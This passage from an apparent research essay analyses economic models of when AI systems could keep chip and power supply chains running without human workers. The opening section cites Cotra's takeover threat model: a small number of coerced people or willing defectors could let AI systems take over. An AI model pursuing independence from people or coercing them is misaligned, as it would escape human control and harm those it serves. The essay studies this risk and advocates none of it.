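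How much geography matters depends on what the person at the mine contributes. If the robot lacks judgment, someone elsewhere could supply it. As Binder points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. A small group could cover many mines that way. But if the robot's hands aren't good enough, someone has to go there. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies, whereas Lee puts more weight on touch, durability and the cost of repairs. This disagreement may explain much of the gap between their numbers.

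Lee and Cotra both expect AI systems to stop needing human skill before they stop needing human bodies. Lee thought that AI systems directing willing people to do physical work could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the supply chain and track how many of these people could die without affecting the AI systems. Once only thousands or hundreds are needed, she argues, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for AI systems to take over.

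### Twentyfold growth without independence

A few remaining human tasks may do little to hold back growth. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers an economy in which machines can do 19 out of every 20 tasks. If everyone who did those 19 moves to the remaining one, it will have 20 times as many workers as before, so output can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more workers. He expects that engineers will probably have found a way to automate the final tasks by then. If output doubles roughly every year, his estimate for a fully automated economy, twentyfold growth would take a little over four years.

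Korinek and Suh's model gives the same number. In it, human work becomes scarce only when the ratio of machine work to human work exceeds β/(1−β), which is 19 when β is 0.95. At that ratio, output is 20 times what the people would make by themselves. The threshold does not depend on σ, as long as σ is above 0, but σ determines how much further output could grow if machines kept multiplying. The limit is 20 times the all-human level under Leontief, about 42 times at σ = 0.2, and 400 times at σ = 0.5. So if the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs, Binder's argument implies output of at least 20 times the all-human level. That condition may be hard to meet quickly, because a former accountant can't repair a lithography machine after a week's training.

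But none of this growth makes the economy independent of people. At the end of the twentyfold expansion in Korinek and Suh's model, people would earn 5 percent of income, the same share as the technicians in the chip factory. If σ is 1 or less, losing all of them would stop production, as it would in the factory. Each unit of output would need only a twentieth as much human work as before the expansion, but the output lost would be 20 times as large.

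Binder's argument seems right about how fast output can grow while people are present. It bears on independence only through his further prediction that engineers will automate the last tasks in time, and he says little about how they would do it.

### An argument for an abrupt change

The case that AI systems would become independent of people abruptly has four premises:

1. Only people can do some of the steps in the AI supply chain.
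2. Those steps are essential.
3. Automating other steps does not make them less essential.
4. Machines take over the last of these steps at about the same time.

If all of this is true, Y₀ stays at zero as long as there is any essential step that only people can do, then quickly rises to nearly full output.

The elasticity affects only whether the steps are essential and whether they remain so as β rises. If σ between tasks is 1 or less, every task is essential, however many of the others machines can do. But σ does not affect whether a robot can replace a turbine blade, or whether robots learn to do that in the same year they learn to mine quartz. In Korinek and Suh's model, the elasticity and the pace of automation are separate assumptions.

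#### Whether only people can do the steps

Today people do many of the steps. According to AI Impacts, each stage of the chip supply chain has only a few key companies, and much of what their staff know is "local and illegible".

Machines may be able to do a task that people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do any task, each with their own productivity, and a firm automates a task when machines become the cheaper choice. People may therefore be doing a task that machines could do only badly or expensively, but even that ability would be enough to keep Y₀ above zero.

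Suppose production has 20 tasks in fixed proportions, so σ is 0, and machines are fully productive at 19 of them. If they are a tenth as productive at the last one, it takes ten times as much machine work. With no people alive, they could still make 20/29, or 69 percent, of what they would make if they were fully productive at all 20. If they are a hundredth as productive at the last task, they could make 17 percent, which is just above the 15 percent needed for upkeep. If they are a thousandth as productive, they could make 2 percent and would slowly run down. So independence could arrive gradually even with strictly fixed proportions, as machines improved from nearly useless at the last task to poor at it.

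Binder gives another reason to doubt a count of the steps people do now. Engineers designed today's production around workers with hands, and much of the dexterity it requires comes from that choice. A robot doesn't need to grip a power tool and pull its trigger if the tool is bolted to its arm. Some steps that look hardest to automate may disappear when engineers redesign the process.

#### Whether the steps are essential

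Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models a product's quality as the quality of every task multiplied together, so failure at any one task ruins the whole product. Chip production is plausibly like this, since a single bad step can ruin a wafer.

The main objection is that a step can be essential to today's supply chain without being essential to every supply chain that could keep AI systems running. For example, the systems might run on older, simpler chips. Lee himself suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

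Output can take years to fall to zero after an essential input is lost. If GPUs last five to seven years and the power stays on, AI systems would have about that long to learn how to make new ones. Lee asked how long it would take the rest of humanity to restart chip production if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thought it could take decades, because the textbooks leave out so much of what the staff know. At that pace, the existing GPUs would wear out before AI systems could replace them.

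Cotra gave two reasons to expect AI systems to be faster. Companies would already have trained them on much of this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and the systems might be much better at learning from textbooks and trial and error. If machines couldn't do every step on the day people died, her argument would only require them to learn the missing ones before the spare parts ran out.

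#### Whether automating other steps changes this

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two complementary sub-tasks. Within each sub-task, people and machines are substitutes. If machines can do only one of the two, adding more machines makes people scarcer relative to machines and more valuable. Labor's share of output rises toward 100 percent, and growth eventually stops unless the number of people or their productivity increases. If machines can do both sub-tasks, labor's share falls toward zero and growth continues without people. The overall elasticity between people and machines moves from below 1 to above 1 when the last sub-task becomes automatable, even though the elasticity between the sub-tasks stays the same.

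Growiec compares two photography companies. Kodak automated parts of its work for decades and at its peak employed nearly 145,300 people, whereas a team of fifteen founded Instagram, which let customers share pictures without any human help. The comparison illustrates how abruptly employment can fall, but it is weak evidence that human work became unnecessary, because it leaves out the people who made the phones and ran the data centers that Instagram depended on.

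His result also assumes that the list of sub-tasks stays the same, but automation often changes the work that remains. Gans and Goldfarb show that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. It also gives workers more time for their remaining tasks, so they do them better. Companies may then reorganize the work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital might have the radiologist both consult with physicians and oversee the AI model, or it might give the oversight to a specialist.

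If AI systems designed more reliable equipment for the chip factory, the technicians would have less work even though no robot had learned to do it. This objection is strong if the question is how many people AI systems need. It is weaker if everyone is dead, because machines would still have to make the repairs that come up once in ten years.

#### Whether machines take over the last steps together

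Cotra expects AI to become capable of many kinds of physical work at around the same time, as happened with intellectual work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with methods that were good for little else. AI then learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at roughly the same time, from training on a very broad range of material. She thinks robots able to handle mining, construction and maintenance would also have to be general-purpose. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra added that she doubts regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed.

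Companies also have reasons to automate steps in groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps without a person in between. Small improvements in AI can then have disproportionate effects on productivity. For example, an AI system that becomes reliable at one difficult step may be able to complete that step and the ones before and after it in a single automated run. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that automating several tasks at once can be profitable when automating any one of them alone would not be.

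How quickly the last tasks are automated depends on how difficulty varies from task to task. Korinek and Suh compare two cases. In the first, the complexity of human tasks has a limit, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, and automation is complete after 20 years in their baseline scenario or five in a faster one. The automated share rises linearly, so if it started from zero, the last tenth of the tasks would take two years or six months, respectively. In the second, complexity has no limit. The share of tasks left to people falls by the same percentage every year, so going from 10 percent to 1 percent takes as long as going from 100 percent to 10 percent, and the share never reaches zero. If σ is 1 or less, machines in this case never become independent of people, though the amount of human work required keeps shrinking toward zero.

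Lee's experience as a reporter makes him expect a long tail of cases that are hard to automate. He recalled that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. He expects specialized robots to be cheaper than humanoid ones for most factory work. They would do 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person did the rest, and companies would expand by adding more robots and more people.

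Some economic evidence supports this. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied computer vision and concluded that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome. For a single firm, automation was worth the cost for only about 11 percent of the pay for work that computer vision could affect. That share rose sharply when the whole economy could share a system's fixed costs.

That finding is about what is worth automating at today's wages, which complicates the argument about independence. If companies keep people on some steps of production because they are cheaper, machines could do those steps at a higher price, so it is false that only people can do them. The supply chain would then be closer to independence than the number of people it employed would suggest. It still might not survive the loss of its workers, because nobody would have had a reason to build the more expensive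 robots. Its survival would depend on whether its existing robots could build the missing ones before too much else broke down.

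## Which elasticity the question is about

Economists use the term elasticity of substitution for several quantities. When technicians left the chip factory in stages, σ measured how easily all machine work could replace all human work. In Korinek and Suh's model, it measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It can also measure how well a robot replaces a technician in a single task, such as changing a valve. These values can differ widely within one factory, so an estimate of one can be misleading about the others.

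### Within tasks, between tasks, and in total

The model that Jones and Tonetti use contains all of these elasticities. The amount of any one task that gets done is

m·X + p·H

where X is the machine-hours spent on the task, H is the person-hours, and m and p are the amounts a machine and a person get done in an hour. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes. If a robot changes half as many valves an hour as a technician, two robots can always replace one technician. But m can be tiny, and if it is zero, no number of robots will change a valve.

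Between tasks, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so changing more valves does little to make up for cleaning fewer wafers.

The elasticity between total machine work and total human work depends on both of these. Suppose technicians' wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If machines keep exactly the tasks they already have, the ratio of machine work to human work rises 2.9 percent, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.3, the same as between tasks. But the higher wage may also make it worthwhile to give robots some of the technicians' tasks. If those tasks took 5 percent of the technicians' hours, the ratio rises 8.6 percent, and an economist who saw only the totals would measure an elasticity of about 0.9. If they took 10 percent, the measured elasticity would be about 1.5. (These figures are illustrative.)

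This switching can only raise the total elasticity, so Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor as an upper bound on σ between tasks. An estimate of 0.5 therefore implies that tasks are complements, but they may still be complements if the estimate is 1.5, as in the example.

Even a high estimate of the elasticity is weak evidence about the tasks that people still do. The factory switched tasks from people to robots where robots were already nearly competitive. If everyone died, output would depend on m in all the other tasks.

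### How an average can hide a bottleneck

Matthew Barnett's estimate in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025) shows how much can depend on a total elasticity. He asked how much the US economy would grow if AI systems could do all the work that people can do from home with a computer. GPT-4o, a language model, labeled 34 percent of the tasks in a large database of US occupations as remote. Barnett then put remote and non-remote work into a CES function, with a weight of 0.34 on remote work, and supposed that AI systems multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000.

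With σ at 0.5, his pessimistic case, output roughly doubles if half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. With σ at 10, which he considered more likely, output grows more than tenfold. If nobody changes jobs, his formula gives about 31 times today's output when remote work increases a hundredfold and about 300 times when it increases a thousandfold.

Barnett based the high value mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the function to data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which he warned readers not to trust. He also cited a review of 682 estimates of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which suggested a value of about 4 after correcting for publication bias.

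The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. An accountant who starts working from home is still doing accounting, so her move shows that more work can be done remotely than it seemed, but not that accounting can replace bricklaying. Barnett acknowledged this alternative explanation and argued that it didn't matter, since a larger share of remote tasks would also make automation very valuable. But the size of the effect depends heavily on which explanation is right. If 60 percent of work were remote and σ were 0.5, output could grow at most 2.5-fold unless people changed jobs.

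A published reply to Barnett raised the more general problem that σ can start high and then collapse. It split the economy into accounting and bricklaying firms, which both use some remote and some non-remote work. Here is a version with simpler, invented numbers. Accounting firms produce 30 percent of output, and 90 percent of their work is remote. Bricklaying firms produce the other 70 percent, and 10 percent of their work is remote. Remote work is then 34 percent of the total, as in Barnett's estimate. Each firm needs its two kinds of work in fixed proportions, but customers switch very easily between accounting and bricklaying, with an elasticity of 16.7.

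For small changes, the economy's σ is a weighted average of the customers' elasticity and the firms' elasticity, which is zero. The weight on the customers' elasticity rises with how much the firms differ in their mix of work, because switching between firms with identical mixes would save no non-remote work. Here that weight is 0.6, so σ starts at 10.

| Remote work, relative to today | Output with σ fixed at 10 | Output with two kinds of firm |
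|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 times | 31 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 times | 303 | 6.1 |

The two economies stay within 1 percent of each other until remote work has grown about seventeenfold. By then, everyone who does non-remote work has moved to an accounting firm. These firms still need non-remote workers for a tenth of their work, so more remote work adds nothing, and σ has fallen from 10 to 0. Nobody could have predicted this drop from earlier data.

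In the reply's examples, a thousandfold increase in remote work multiplied output by between 2.3 and 300, although σ started near 10 in all of them. The examples assume that customers would readily accept the products of remote work, such as tax returns, in place of physical ones, such as walls. But they show that even a σ of 10, measured accurately, would not rule out a bottleneck.

Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, every firm uses fixed proportions, but firms differ in how they use AI, and these differences make the economy as a whole behave like a CES function. An economy can therefore have a σ well above zero even if σ is zero in every firm.

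AI chips are a real example of a bottleneck hidden in a total. Each one combines logic dies, which do the computing, with stacks of fast memory, joined by special packaging. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Figures for the whole semiconductor industry would have suggested plenty of room to make more AI chips.

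### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Barnett considered an economy in which AI can do only some of the work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyzes one in which AI can do all of it, and asks which work people would keep. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute.

His answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

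A bottleneck in this sense doesn't have to be an essential input. In a CES function with σ = 2, output stays above zero when any one task is removed. But if the amount of that task is fixed while output grows, the value of one more unit of it rises in proportion to the square root of output, so the task is still a bottleneck. The same happens for any finite σ, at a speed that depends on σ.

Restrepo proves that if compute keeps growing, AI systems eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose people alone did one such kind of work. The rest of the economy would grow with compute while their contribution stayed fixed, so more of their work would become ever more valuable. At some point it would pay to use compute for it, however inefficiently. From then on, human work adds to output instead of multiplying it. If all work is a bottleneck, output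 is proportional to

compute + the compute that would be needed to do people's work

If people disappear, the second term falls to zero and the first remains. As compute grows, the second term becomes a negligible share of the total. Restrepo concludes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

This claim about independence depends mostly on two of Restrepo's assumptions: that computer systems can do every kind of work, including controlling whatever machines physical tasks require, and that compute grows without limit for reasons outside the model. The model leaves out the work needed to make compute grow, such as mining quartz, running chip factories and repairing power plants. Restrepo therefore shows how little human work would matter once AI systems could do everything and had plenty of compute, but not whether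 they could maintain and expand that compute by themselves.

His model does help with whether the change would be abrupt. If a shortage of compute is holding back the transition, automation spreads gradually. In that case AI systems can already do every task at some cost, so Y₀, the output without people, is above zero while people are still working, and it grows with compute. If the obstacle is an essential task that still lacks an algorithm, Y₀ is zero until somebody finds one. Y₀ may then jump, because plenty of compute is already available to run the algorithm.

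In *Discussion*, a comment published with the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that compute could hardly replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. They add that this may not matter, since automating enough tasks, rather than all of them, would let output grow without limit. They also point out that scarce minerals could restrict growth even if AI could do all human work.

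Their objection most relevant to independence is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. They note that annual improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They want future models to include the production of compute, which would bring chip factories and their workers back into the analysis.

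### Whose output counts

The athletes matter to national output, but the AI supply chain could operate without them. National output also includes child care, restaurant meals and legal advice. If people kept all of those jobs forever, human work would remain important to the economy, yet AI systems might not need any of it. Binder makes the same point about growth, arguing that automated industry can expand just as fast whether or not AI can replace lawyers or babysitters.

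National figures can also make AI systems look less dependent than they are. Part of a national economy's flexibility comes from consumers switching between goods, such as watching a film if restaurants close. A power plant that is missing a transformer can't switch so easily. An industry can also be vital to AI but barely register in national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, describes a metal that comes almost entirely from refineries in one country and makes up a negligible share of the cost of the chip that needs it.

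The choice of output also changes how much compute AI systems would need. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21, based on data from early 2023. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain provides, matching eight billion people would take 80,000 times the world's 2023 compute, while matching the ten million workers in the earlier example of an AI supply chain would take only 100 times. These figures are rough, and AI systems may need much less compute than a brain for many tasks, but the ratio between the two requirements depends only on the number of people.

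However, child care would count if AI systems still needed a large human workforce, because somebody would have to raise the next generation of technicians.

### A fully automated economy

Binder's calculation covers the industries that matter for building more machines. In a made-up example with a single industry, for every dollar of yearly output, the industry uses 50 cents of materials, spends 8 cents replacing what wears out, and needs 70 cents' worth of buildings and equipment. If it pays no wages and sells nothing to consumers, it has 42 cents left to reinvest. That buys enough buildings and equipment to produce another 60 cents a year (0.42/0.70), so the industry grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

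*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer version of Binder's analysis, does this for the whole US economy at once. The government's 2017 tables track 402 industries, and the calculation uses 398 of them. If q is the list of their outputs, it solves

q = Mq + Dq + gKq

where M gives the materials each industry buys from every other, D the replacements for what wears out, K the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and g the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest g that all industries can sustain together. The mix of industries that achieves it is very different from today's. Machinery rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent.

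At current operating hours, output would double every 1.1 years if labor were free. Paying for the robots and compute that replace workers raises that to 1.2 years, or to 2.1 years if they cost ten times as much as Binder expects. The doubling time is about a year and a half after allowing for construction delays, harder mining and the replacement of fossil fuels. All these figures assume the economy reinvests everything it makes. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production completely would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research.

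The calculation assumes that materials combine in fixed proportions, as in Leontief's original tables, so σ between steel and electricity is 0. It assumes the opposite about people, with robots and compute replacing all human labor in proportion to what each industry pays for it. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets industries change their mix of inputs, for example by using more labor-intensive methods once robots have made labor cheap. Fixed proportions are therefore a cautious assumption about growth. Complete replacement of people is not a cautious assumption about independence, because it makes Y₀ equal to full output from the start. The results show how fast self-sufficient AI could grow, but they are not evidence that AI will become self-sufficient.

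The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy and each industry as uniform. Its figures for buildings and equipment are coarser, covering only about 70 groups of industries. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that factories for the most advanced chips might be the real constraint. Binder doubted this but granted that the data might not show such a bottleneck within a larger sector. The shortage of memory and packaging in 2025 gives the reader's suggestion some support.

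### Labor's share of the AI supply chain

The chip factory in the earlier examples spent 5 percent of its costs on people, but real factories spend more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Share for Manufacturing* (2026) puts labor at 33 percent of production costs in US factories that made semiconductors and other electronic components in 2023. The Bureau's figure for electrical equipment is 23.5 percent.

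With this higher share, and machines doing the other 67 percent, losing everyone would leave 45 percent of output at σ = 2, compared with 90 percent in the original example. Keeping 15 percent of present output, which was enough for upkeep in the earlier example, would require a σ of at least 1.27 instead of 1.03.

Even these shares count only a factory's own workers, not the people who made the chemicals and machine parts it bought. If purchases were a third of the factory's costs, and labor made up a quarter of the cost of producing them, labor's share would rise from 33 to about 41 percent. Including the people who made what those suppliers bought would raise it further.

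Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for the whole AI supply chain, including the chip factories in Asia, although input-output tables would be a natural way to make one. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) reports that data centers create few permanent jobs relative to the money invested, and that most of the construction jobs are temporary. This is a reason to count the builders as well as the operators, since an AI population that wanted to grow would need both.

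Labor's share can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. In US semiconductor and component factories, labor's share fell from 37 percent in 1987 to 18 percent in 2011, then jumped to 28 percent the next year. Technology is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the jump probably reflects prices, accounting or a change in what the factories made.

### When one failure ruins the product

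A CES function measures tasks by their quantity. Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) multiplies their qualities instead, as Gans and Goldfarb do. This resembles the Cobb-Douglas function, except that the exponents add up to the number of tasks instead of to 1. A small improvement in every task can therefore raise output greatly.

Suppose a wafer goes through 500 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. With people looking after the machines, each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and 61 percent of wafers come out good. Without people, the machines can still do every step, but less reliably. If each step succeeds 99.4 percent of the time, the factory makes 8 percent as many good wafers as before. At 99.6 percent, it makes 22 percent as many. An improvement of 0.2 percentage points could therefore be enough for the factory to meet an upkeep requirement of 15 percent.

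The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, because real factories inspect wafers during production and can correct some mistakes. A factory can also make up for bad wafers by starting more wafers, if it has the materials and can tell which ones are good.

The O-ring model still lets each task succeed or fail separately. Demirer and colleagues describe chains of steps in which a person checks only the last result, which links the tasks. Suppose a report takes two steps, an AI system succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and a person needs 10 minutes to check a result. If the result fails the check, the AI tries again. Considered alone, the first step should go to the person, who could do it by hand in 5 minutes but would spend an average of 11 minutes checking the AI's attempts.

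But if the AI does both steps and the person checks only the final report, the job takes about 12 minutes of human time, compared with 16 if the person does the first step. In this example, the firm should hand the first step to the AI once the AI's success rate at each step passes 73 percent. Below that level, better AI saves some checking time but doesn't change who does which step.

Demirer and colleagues find some evidence that firms automate steps in groups, using data on how people use AI at work. AI-executed steps tend to occur next to each other, and AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighboring ones. This doesn't show that firms will automate the last steps. In the model, a person still checks the end of every chain. The data also come largely from work on computers, where a failed attempt does little harm, whereas a robot that fails halfway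 through repairing a turbine may leave it more damaged than before.

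## What estimates for capital and labor show

Nobody seems to have estimated how easily machines can replace people in the AI supply chain. Economists have, however, made thousands of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, where capital means every kind of building, machine, computer and program. The more careful recent estimates mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Taken at face value, they imply that human work is essential, but they come from economies in which people never became scarce.

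### Separating prices from technology

Firms use more capital per hour of work when wages, w, rise relative to the cost of renting capital, r. The simplest way to estimate σ is to compare years, industries or regions and measure the percentage change in the ratio of capital K to labor L when w/r changes by 1 percent. Where data on capital are poor, economists can use shares of income instead, because higher wages raise labor's share if σ is below 1 and lower it if σ is above 1.

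The trouble is that technology changes along with prices. Let A be the productivity of an hour of work and B the productivity of a unit of capital. With a CES function, a firm that minimizes its costs then follows

growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1−σ) × growth of A/B

Suppose K/L and w/r both grow 3 percent a year. If A/B is constant, σ must be 1. But if A/B also grows 3 percent a year, every value of σ fits, because σ × 3 + (1−σ) × 3 is always 3. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that economists can't determine σ from records of output, inputs and prices unless they also assume something about how technology changed.

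US data look much like the second case. Jones and Tonetti calculate that between 1950 and 2023, A grew 2.3 percent a year in US private business while B fell 1.0 percent a year. Capital's and labor's shares of income were fairly stable, so an economist who assumed that technology favored neither input would estimate σ to be near 1, whatever its true value.

In their model, B falls because automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks, even though machines did not get worse over those years. A rises because people concentrate on fewer tasks. Automation is therefore a technical change biased toward one input, and estimates that leave out this bias can make substitution look easier than it is.

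### Estimates from 0.3 to 1.25

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), is the largest survey of this work. It covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value. The team recorded 71 features of how researchers had produced each estimate, then calculated an expected average of 0.3 for studies without three particular problems.

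One problem is publication bias. Since σ can't be negative, researchers tend to discard estimates that come out negative or very low by chance, while estimates that are too high by chance look reasonable and get published. Another is comparing countries, which differ in many ways besides their wages and capital costs. The last is leaving out the equation that links the amount of capital firms use to its price. The 0.3 therefore reflects more than a correction for publication bias. It predicts what a study would find if it followed what Gechert and colleagues consider good practice, which most of the studies did not.

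Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021) avoids the problem of changing technology by comparing American manufacturing plants at the same point in time. A plant in a high-wage area has access to much the same technology as a plant elsewhere, so differences in how they use labor are better evidence of substitution. The paper then adds the effect of production moving between plants with different mixes of inputs, as when customers switched between accounting and bricklaying firms in the earlier example. It estimates a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole, with a slight decline since 1970.

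Alwyn Young (2025) used the history of American industries instead, with a production function that also includes the materials and services firms buy. He estimated a σ of 0.4 to 0.5 and was the first to document in detail that B had been falling.

The best-known estimate above 1 is by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*. Labor's share of income had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s, and machinery had become cheaper relative to consumer goods. The share tended to fall more where machinery's relative price fell faster, as expected if σ is above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25 and attributed roughly half of the global decline in labor's share to cheaper investment goods.

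Their method relies on comparing countries, which Gechert and colleagues associate with inflated estimates. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short argued in 2020 that the comparison also omits a variable that affects the cost of capital, and that the corrected elasticity is no higher than about 1. Oberfield and Raval give another reason for doubt, since under their estimates faster accumulation of capital cannot explain why labor's share fell in American manufacturing. Biased technical change is the more likely cause.

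Even an elasticity of 1.25 would not make machines clearly independent of people. In the earlier example, US semiconductor factories would need 1.27 to cover upkeep without people. In an economy where labor earns 60 percent of income, an elasticity of 1.25 would leave only about 1 percent of output without human work.

### Computers' falling share of income

Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3, based partly on the estimates by Gechert and colleagues, Oberfield and Raval, and Young. They treat the capital-labor elasticity as an upper bound on σ between tasks, so a capital-labor estimate of 0.3 would put that σ at 0.3 or lower.

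Jones's later work seems to use a lower value. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes the model with σ at 0.2. In September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the same parameter at 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They trace that value to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations and note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. Jones is an author of both this paper and the one the blog post describes, so the choice of value is not settled.

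Jones and Tonetti also have more direct evidence, which is the share of American business income that pays for computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power has grown enormously, and a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, their share should have risen as they became abundant.

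Computers' share of income fell by less than a third after 2000, which supports a σ below 1, but not one as low as 0.3. In a CES function, the share of income going to a fixed set of tasks is proportional to their quantity relative to total output, raised to the power ρ. Suppose computing grew a thousandfold relative to output over that period. At σ = 0.3, where ρ is about −2.3, computers' share would have shrunk by a factor of ten million. If nothing else had changed, the actual fall would imply a σ of about 0.95.

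Firms also kept finding new tasks for computers, which raises computers' share in Jones and Tonetti's model. The observed decline could therefore fit a σ of 0.3, but only if new uses offset nearly all of the much larger fall that this value implies. The data also predate much of the recent spending on AI data centers.

### What unlimited automation of some tasks would add

With σ below 1, even infinitely productive machines have a limited effect if they can do only some tasks. Jones and Tonetti divide tasks into a group whose output becomes infinite and a group whose output stays the same. Since ρ is negative, the first group's term in the CES function falls to zero. If that group used to account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

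(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This expression also gave the output left after a withdrawal when σ was above 1. The table shows the result as a multiple of present output.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third of costs | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of costs | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |

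Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work's share of income at one third, assuming that labor receives two thirds of income and that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely with a computer. They put the gain at 18 percent with σ = 0.3, although their formula gives closer to 19. Jones later made a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, reports that replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19 percent if such labor makes up 50 percent of inputs. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2, but a gain of 35 percent at σ = 0.3.

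The calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. Suppose cognitive labor, other labor and capital each account for a third of costs, and all the cognitive workers move to the other jobs and do them equally well. With σ = 0.3 and the same amount of capital, output rises by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. The true gain would probably be between the two, because many of the workers would need years of training.

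### Two futures that look alike for 75 years

To simulate growth over time, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines take over tasks. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. For US private business, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

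In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. Their conclusions depend heavily on it. With the estimated rate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If the true rate were half as high, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 has a smaller effect, reducing the minimum to 2.2 points.

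The simulations add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In one calibration, machines improve at the historical rate for private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

At historical rates, growth increases so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The figure was 19 percent in the January version and 15 percent in slides from a May talk by Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

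At the computer industry's rates, simulated growth exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040 (the May slides put the 2040 figure at 13 percent). Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks can only ever be done by people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run American average, so its dates are better read as years elapsed since the start than as a forecast.

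Jones and Tonetti summarize how strongly growth feeds on itself in a number, Φ, which depends on σ and the rate of automation, among other things. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and otherwise settles at a steady rate. Φ is 2.06 at the computer industry's rates and 0.95 at historical rates. At 0.95, growth would reach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.90, it would reach 9 percent. With Φ so close to 1, small errors in the data can greatly change the long-run prediction.

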